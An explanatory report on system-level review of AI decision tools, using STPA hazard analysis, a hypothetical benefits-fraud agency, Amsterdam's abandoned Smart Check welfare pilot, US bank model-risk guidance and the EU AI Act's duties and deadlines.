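*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that uses an off-the-shelf tool and has little capacity for oversight. The EU's AI Act puts both in the same risk class. The hospital surveys showed a similar divide between rural hospitals and well-resourced ones.

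Part of the problem is that a test takes about as much work for a small organisation as for a large one. If checking each of 300 test cases takes half an hour, the test takes 150 hours. That is about five seconds per claim for the benefits agency, which has 100,000 claims a year, and four and a half minutes per claim for a local council with 2,000.

A small deployer also has too few cases, so money alone would not solve the problem. With fraud at 1%, the council receives about 20 fraudulent claims a year. If the model caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The council would need several years of claims to get a useful estimate, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

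Councils could share the work by running one test on their combined claims, using test cases and software supplied by the developer. A shared test would miss whatever is unusual about one council's claimants. A council could also have a caseworker review every flag before acting on it. At the same error rates as the benefits agency's model, the council would get about 115 flags a year, which would take about 58 hours to review. It would still know little about the model, but it would find most of the wrong flags before any household lost a payment.

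## What does a review of the whole system involve?

A council that has a caseworker check every flag makes its use of the model safer without changing the model. More generally, engineers who work on aircraft and power stations treat safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and nobody can establish it by inspecting each part separately.

### Safety as a problem of control

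Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed the theory behind this approach in the early 2000s. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates it with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to run its descent engines until sensors in its legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, the sensors and the software had all worked as designed.

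Leveson and Thomas describe safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and uses feedback about the result to update its picture of that process. If the feedback is wrong or missing, the controller can cause an accident even when it follows its rules perfectly.

In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe an example from 2021. A program called the rightsizer reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that does not use them all. It received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a drastic reduction. The software delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no notice that the change was pending, and the reduction caused a significant outage.

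### A hazard analysis of the benefits agency

The handbook's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, summarises its four steps: decide which losses to prevent, model the system, identify the behaviour to prevent, and work out how that behaviour could occur.

Suppose the benefits agency plans to hold the payment on every flagged claim until a caseworker has reviewed it, as a compromise between giving the claim a second look and stopping its payment. The model flags about 115 claims a week, but the agency has enough staff to review only 100.

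In the first step, the reviewers list the losses, which can involve anything that matters to the people with a stake in the system. A loss need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, includes loss of fairness. The reviewers then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. In the agency's case, eviction is a loss and a long wait for money is the hazard. The agency can control how long a family waits, but whether the family is evicted also depends on the landlord and the family's savings. The reviewers then invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

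| Hazard | Possible loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An honest household waits more than ten working days for its payment | Debt or eviction | The agency pays within ten working days unless a caseworker has found evidence of fraud |
| The agency pays a fraudulent claim | Public money | The agency prevents the payment or recovers the money |
| A decision about a person relies on a score that nobody has tested for that decision | Unfair refusal of a home or benefit | Every use of the score has its own test and a named owner |

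Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in the list, because a hazard such as "unsafe payment" does not specify what to prevent.

For the second step, the reviewers draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and which feedback each controller receives. In table form, the agency's might look like this:

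| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's director | Decides what a flag leads to | Fraud detected, money saved | Missed rent among honest households |
| Fraud team | Sets the threshold | Caseworkers' decisions | Other departments' use of the score |
| Payment software | Holds or releases a payment | Flags, caseworkers' decisions | How long the household has waited |
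| Caseworker | Clears or refuses a claim | The claim file | When the household's rent is due |

The last column is often the most useful. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that teams new to STPA often find missing or inadequate feedback while still drawing the diagram. Developers usually think carefully about how a program acts, but much less about how it receives information about the results.

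In the third step, the reviewers go through each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four ways. For the payment software's hold, they are:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The software pays a fraudulent claim that the model cleared |
| The controller takes it | The software holds the payment of an honest household with no savings |
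| The timing or order is wrong | The hold begins before the agency has told the household how to respond |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The hold continues after a caseworker has cleared the claim |

Each entry has to include the circumstances. A two-day hold may be harmless for a household with savings but serious for one whose rent is due tomorrow.

The last step is to find the causes, which STPA calls loss scenarios. These include reasons a controller might take an unsafe action and reasons a safe action might have no effect. For example, a caseworker might clear a claim, but the payment software might import caseworkers' decisions only once a month.

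Another cause is the queue. Each week 115 flagged claims arrive and caseworkers review 100, so the backlog grows by 15. During the fourteenth week it passes 200 claims, or two weeks' work, and newly flagged households begin to wait more than ten working days. After 50 weeks the backlog is 750 claims and the wait is seven and a half weeks. About 650 of those 750 households are honest. Yet the model makes no more mistakes than it did in validation, the caseworkers work at the planned speed, and the software works as designed.

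The queue also affects which claims the agency should flag. Suppose again that a missed fraud costs €1,900, that reviewing an honest claim costs €100, and that a household that misses its rent suffers €1,900 of damage. If one in ten wrongly flagged households misses its rent, a false flag costs €290 on average, and the agency should flag claims with more than a 13% chance of fraud. If half do, a false flag costs €1,050 on average and the threshold should be 36%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how many caseworkers the agency employs.

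### Users, appeals and the off switch

The reviewers can now list everyone who uses the score. The fraud team does not know that the housing department uses it, so the reviewers would find the department by checking which accounts have read the score database.

| User of the score | Action | Cost of a score that is too high | Cost of a score that is too low | Who can stop it | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
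| Payment software | Holds the payment | Lost income, missed rent | Public money | Head of benefits | A phone line to a caseworker who can release the payment that day |
| Caseworkers | Decide the claim with the score in view | Refusal of a valid claim | Too little scrutiny of a fraudulent one | Head of casework | A second caseworker who has not seen the score |
| Housing department | Chooses which applicants to check | A longer wait for a home | A home for a fraudulent applicant | Nobody at present | None, because applicants do not know about the score |

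An appeal corrects individual mistakes and gives the agency feedback it would otherwise lack, but it may do little for trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

The agency should also decide in advance when to switch off each use. If the backlog passes 200 claims, the software could release the held payments while the reviews continue. If too few flags are correct, caseworkers could stop seeing the scores. The housing department should stop using the score immediately and resume only if somebody tests it on housing applicants.

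Switching off a model may take more than ending the project. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the risks that remain after an AI system fails, discusses a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it could not reliably correct the tool's bias against women. A reduced version reportedly remained in limited use into 2018. If the agency switched off its model, old flags would stay in claimants' files and the housing department might still have a copy of the scores, so somebody would have to find and delete both.

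A model card could contain the model's error rates and a warning against stopping payments. Its author could not know that 115 flags arrive each week for 100 places in the review schedule, that the payment software imports decisions monthly, or that nobody has the authority to stop the housing department. These are facts about the agency, and they can change while the model stays the same.

### Applications to AI

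Researchers have started to use STPA on real AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to a model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm in Canada that sets insulin doses, and tools that generate images for film storyboards.

One hazard in the sepsis case was a clinician misdiagnosing the baby. A clinician who trusts the alert too much or misreads it could make this mistake even if an audit of the alert's accuracy or fairness found nothing wrong. The control diagram also led the researchers to ask what the hospital expects of its doctors. The alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if they have to act on it, the model in effect controls them, even though its official role is to advise.

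The diagram also helps reviewers locate the source of a mistake. The same misdiagnosis could result from a gap in the training data that the data team never mentioned to the model's developers, from poor model training, or from a doctor who does not understand the alert. It could also result from two of these together, and reviewers looking for a single faulty part would then miss the explanation.

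Rismani and colleagues had to adapt parts of the method because engineers traditionally apply STPA to machines with fixed abilities. AI models change as developers retrain and update them, and users find new purposes for them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, proposes two constraints to address this problem. Safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

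### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Before Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, the city took many of the precautions that a system review would recommend. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the project with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

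The city had good reason to be careful after a national scandal over childcare benefits. Authorities who had used a risk algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to replace the first screening with Smart Check, so that it would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

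Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it calculates scores, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

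To test the model for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness, and the original model's results depended heavily on which definition was used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
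| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That percentage equals the error rate among people who do not need investigating, multiplied by the proportion of the group they make up. If that proportion differs between groups, a model that wrongly flags some people cannot equalise both the percentage and the error rate.

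In a trial without consequences for applicants, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Data scientists then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigating and more to those in which a Western applicant had. They did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

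The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked.

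Part of the failure lay in the model, and a better model review might have caught it. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

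Chance may explain some of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, the project's manager, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would probably have settled the question, but more people would have faced investigation in the meantime.

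In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The pilot was a good safeguard. The city had decided beforehand to judge the model on bias and accuracy, it measured both in use, and somebody with authority ended the project when the results were poor. But accounts differ on how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The register describes staff checking the model's flags, which would not show whom they would have flagged without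 the model.

Before the pilot, the city also heard a more basic objection from its Participation Council, a 15-member group that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, and in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project altogether. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Whether scoring everyone is disproportionate is a question about losses, which belongs in the first step of an STPA. The city had already been designing Smart Check for about two years when the council met the developers in late 2021.

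After ending the pilot, the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. A system review should compare a model with what the organisation would do without it, and then address the faults of that alternative too.

The documentation was also out of date. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as judging applications better than staff and treating most groups more equally. The pilot had suggested otherwise two years earlier.

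### Deciding what to measure

Most organisations would struggle to find ready-made measures for a review like this. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 ethics measures, most of which assess the model or its output, and found that about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Of the trust measures, 96.4% assessed how people interact with the output, so researchers know how to study users. But few measures came with guidance on which results should lead an organisation to change its system, and few papers explained how a measure relates to the harm people experience.

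*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that organisations describe the context of use before they choose metrics. The process involves interviewing managers, staff and people whom the system could affect, studying how the work is really done, and recording the results in a Context Brief. The brief sets out the workflow, the pressures on staff, what remains uncertain and what evidence is needed. It links each concern to something an evaluator can observe, and states whether tests on the model's outputs are enough or somebody has to watch the system in use.

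One example is a publicly owned railway that wants to use an AI tool to rank job applicants for safety-critical posts. Its managers might ask whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, whether staff will lose skills by relying on it, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. The order of the ranking can also influence recruiters, particularly if they are short of time and start at the top. An evaluator who tested only the accuracy of the scores would miss that effect.

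Holmes and colleagues argue that evaluators who skip this work make three mistakes. They credit or blame the model for effects that come from the workplace, they rely on convenient measures that drift from what matters, and they base decisions on numbers with no stable connection to people's lives. The benefits agency could easily make the first mistake. If missed rent rose during the year, a reviewer might blame the model's accuracy when the cause was the growing backlog.

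The Context Brief overlaps with the first step of STPA because both start with asking people what matters to them, so an agency could use one set of interviews for both. STPA is then used to find ways to control the hazards, while the brief leads to a plan for measuring them. The railway example is only an illustration, so it does not show that the extra work leads to better decisions.

### Boundaries, costs and checklists

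A system review needs a boundary, because no agency can analyse every consequence of a decision. A held payment might lead to an eviction, a child's change of school and years of lower earnings. Leveson and Thomas's practical rule is to draw the boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind that would carry it. The agency would include the hold, the queue and access to the scores, and leave out the landlord. Evictions would still count as a loss, so they would affect how long a hold may last.

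The diagram does not have to be large. Holthaus reports that a typical one for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, and that an analysis using a four-box diagram immediately showed that feedback was missing.

Teams can abuse this rule. The fraud team could leave the housing department outside the boundary by arguing that it does not control the department, even though it controls who can read the scores. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can use the method's flexibility to omit awkward parts of a system. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds carry out the review separately and compare their lists. If the boundary is written down, outsiders can at least challenge it.

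Estimates of the effort involved vary. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods, though they are describing their own method, while *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it labour-intensive. Google's engineers report that an analysis takes them a matter of engineer-weeks. For the benefits agency, eight weeks of one person's time would be about 320 hours, compared with the roughly 2,500 hours that caseworkers spend on false flags each year. An analysis of that length would make little sense for the local council with 2,000 claims, which needs only about 58 hours a year to review all its flags. The council could instead list the users, actions and appeal routes in an afternoon and catch many of the same problems.

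Expertise may be harder to find than time. Google gave its staff a three-day workshop on STPA, but only about half of those who registered attended. Holthaus says most attendees never tried the method on their own systems. Language models could do some of the repetitive work, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool of this kind and finds new hazards, such as a report emailed before its errors are resolved.

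A system review can also become a set of boxes to tick. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, said that the city used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend and still went ahead with a bad idea. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, regards what counts as justified profiling as a political question that does not fit in a checkbox. The council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

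No procedure can prevent this completely, but some arrangements make it less likely. The reviewers can start before anyone has built the model, when the project is still easy to abandon. Their report can compare the model with alternatives, including one that uses no model. De Zwart, for instance, asked why Amsterdam did not use an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A review that cannot stop a project is probably only a formality, so somebody whose career does not depend on the project can be given the power to stop it.

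### Evidence that reviews reduce harm

There is reasonable evidence that STPA finds problems. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons it identified every cause that older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no component failure. Google's engineers say that it has revealed hundreds of scenarios in their systems before any of them caused an outage. But identifying more scenarios does not necessarily reduce the number of accidents, and some of the extra scenarios might never have happened.

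*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google that comes closest to measuring the benefit of such a review. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google, which has unusually skilled engineers, made this estimate in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of software services. Google can usually tell when a service is down, but the benefits agency may never learn that a family missed its rent.

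The evidence for AI systems that make decisions about people is weaker still. The three case studies by Rismani and colleagues show that analysts can apply the method to AI, but the lead author carried out all three analyses, and the study did not track whether the hazards later occurred or were prevented. Amsterdam's pilot limited how many people a poor model could affect, but the city had no better process to return to.

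*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency's system that draws on five years of decisions, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI works inside the organisations that deploy it. A direct test of system reviews would randomly assign them to some of the agencies about to introduce a model, then compare how many people in each group lost income or a home through a mistake. There appears to be no published study of this kind. It would need many agencies, and all of them, including those without a review, would have to measure harm to households.

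## What do current rules require beyond the model?

An organisation may be legally required to carry out parts of a system review. How much it has to do depends on its business and location. The rules also differ in whether the reviewer examines the model, the system around it or the company that built it. US bank supervisors were the first to write detailed rules for governing models, and they replaced those rules in April 2026.

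### Bank models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) in 2011. An OCC bulletin from 2000 had concentrated on validation. The 2011 guidance added development, use and governance, including who should have the authority to restrict a model's use.

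It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A model has one component that takes in data and assumptions, one that does the calculation, and one that reports the result to the business. So if a loan officer misreads a confusing risk report, the fault lies partly in the model, whereas a narrower definition would place it in the surrounding system.

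The 2011 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences when people base decisions on wrong or misused model outputs. The model may contain errors, or the bank may misuse a model that works, for example by applying one built on the records of salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, repeats almost word for word the warning that a sound model with accurate outputs can still pose a high risk if the bank misapplies it. Much of the rest is narrower or less specific than before.

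| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to produce estimates | Only a complex one, which excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Cases in which staff override the model | Bank analyses the reasons and the results | No mention |
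| Inventory of models | Purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs from other models | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Vendor models | Vendor supplies test results and limitations, bank plans for losing the vendor | Bank seeks to understand and monitor the model, but may not get its code or data |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The 2026 guidance is more explicit than its predecessor about how use affects risk. A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is the nature and importance of the task. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it need do little more than identify the model and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material. Two banks with the same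 model can therefore need to give it very different amounts of scrutiny, which is close to system governance.

But the bank judges both factors from its own point of view. A model that freezes 200 accounts a year affects a tiny share of a large bank's business, even if most of the 200 customers then cannot pay their rent. The bank might still treat the model as important because it helps it meet anti-money-laundering rules, but that judgment would not take the missed rent into account.

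Both versions tell banks to consider risk in aggregate, since models can depend on each other or share data and assumptions. The housing department had this problem when the fraud team corrected its scores. The OCC also told banks to test how a model's results affect other models that take them as inputs, and to list each model's outputs and their intended use. The 2026 guidance keeps the general principle about dependencies but omits these two instructions, which were the most likely to expose an undeclared consumer of a model's outputs.

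Both also call for outcomes analysis, where "outcomes" means the actual values of whatever the model predicted. A bank that predicts default compares its predictions with actual defaults, and this comparison does not include what happened to the applicants it refused.

SR 26-2 does not state whose finances count when assessing model risk, but its examples of that risk, which are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk decisions, all suggest the bank's. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy applicants and loses $200 of profit on each, or $100,000 in total. The applicants borrow elsewhere and pay $1,500 more each, or $750,000 in total. The bank could follow SR 26-2 faithfully by recording its own $100,000 loss and ignoring the applicants' $750,000.

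The 2011 definition of model risk was broader than the new one, but its examples of harm were also the bank's own: financial loss, poor decisions and damage to its reputation. It described model risk as "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". Customers' losses could count indirectly if they damaged the bank's reputation, but the new guidance does not mention reputation. Other law fills part of the gap. For instance, US lenders may not discriminate by race or sex, whatever their model guidance covers.

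The new guidance also applies to fewer banks. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the organisation's size, according to its cover letter. The 2026 version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may need it too. It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

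The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank's credit model scores an applicant and a language model then summarises the file for the loan officer, the guidance covers the score but not the summary, even though the officer may rely more on the summary. A footnote leaves controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management.

Commentators disagree about what this means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. Another American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left the technology out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. The footnote supports the second reading but gives banks almost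 no guidance. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request would not itself set any rules.

### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding law and regulates models and systems separately. Under Recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Because an interface can be enough, the Act's "system" does not automatically include the caseworkers and the queue. The Act covers those through separate duties on the organisation that uses the system.

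The duties on models apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A company that builds a benefits chatbot on somebody else's model is therefore entitled to some of the information that deployers often lack, and it can use a dedicated channel to report a developer that withholds it.

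Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, if talks with a developer fail, the Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to the model, require measures to reduce the risks, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn.

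Unlike the American bank supervisors, the European Commission believes its rules already cover AI agents. The AI Act does not define the term, but an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

Oversight can be divided too. The AI Office usually supervises both the model and the system if one company develops both. But if the benefits agency's supplier builds a system on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system. If a fault arose between the model and the system, the two supervisors would have to share information, as would the two companies.

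### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Annex III would probably cover the benefits agency's fraud system. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and gives different duties to providers and deployers.

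Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate those that arise from foreseeable misuse, and use data collected after the system is on the market to find others. Recital 65 adds risks that arise from the interaction between the system and its environment.

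However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information, according to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial copy of the Act's text. The provider of the fraud system could warn that it will flag about 115 claims a week, but could not hire the caseworkers to review them, so the growing backlog would be largely the agency's problem.

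Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. It also mentions the tendency to over-rely on a machine. The deployer must supply these people, and according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list matches the conditions for useful human review fairly well, but it does not mention time. "Support" could be read to include enough time, though an agency in a hurry could argue that it does not.

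Article 26 gives deployers several other duties:

- follow the instructions for use and monitor the system on the basis of them
- suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
- tell people that a high-risk system on the Annex III list helps to make decisions about them

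The last duty would make a big difference to a household whose late payment now looks like an ordinary delay. The first duty is weaker than it appears, because the deployer monitors what the provider's instructions describe. If those instructions cover accuracy and drift but not waiting times, the agency could follow them fully while the average household waited seven weeks.

Article 27 is more likely to reveal the backlog. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. An honest assessment by the benefits agency would include the risk that households miss rent payments. But the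 assessment is a forecast, which the agency updates if something relevant changes. Article 27 does not require anyone to count how many households later miss a payment.

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. *Article 72* of the Act includes interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software. Providers who take this seriously could find some of the errors that spread from one program to the next. But the data is meant to show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and much of it would have to come from deployers, who may not have measured the effects on people either.

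The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause.

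Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes the definition of a serious incident, which covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single late payment probably does not qualify. If the fraud system discriminated against immigrants, the breach of their rights would qualify, but somebody would first have to compare error rates between groups to find it.

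### Which European duties apply now

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start. The dates below come from that regulation and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
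| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation; duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; older generators of synthetic content must mark their output |
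| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the rules for general-purpose models are in force and enforceable, while most of the rules about how organisations use high-risk systems are at least a year away. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, which cover monitoring and incident reports. But these articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so they will probably have no practical effect before then.

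The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These are good reasons to give providers more time, since a company can hardly design a product to a standard that does not exist, but they are less convincing for deployers. An agency can put a competent person in charge and tell households about the system without a European standard, although some of its other duties depend on the provider's instructions.

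If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The same rule covers later copies of that system. The benefits agency could buy an unchanged fraud system in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply, if another customer had bought the same system before December 2027. A private company could use an unchanged older system indefinitely without meeting those duties.

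The test is whether a system's design has changed significantly, so it can miss harms that come from how the system is used. If the agency stopped payments on flagged claims instead of giving them a second look, the switch might take only one line in the payment software. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that is a significant change to the system's design, even though it would matter more to the households than any other change the agency could make.

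The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. By September 2027, the Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring after sale, instead of the binding template the original Act called for. Deployers may refer to an existing data protection assessment when they assess the impact on fundamental rights, which saves work but could encourage them to copy from a document written for a different purpose.

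At least one change makes the law stricter. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider must help it. The amended text specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider that doesn't help can be fined, but it can avoid the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Large suppliers will probably put this statement in their standard terms.

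Households still have some protection during the delay, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The legal status of SCHUFA's model therefore depended on how lenders used its scores, which could not be determined by examining the model.

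### US federal agencies

American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum does not bind companies, states or the courts, and it exempts national security systems. Its strictest requirements concern "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

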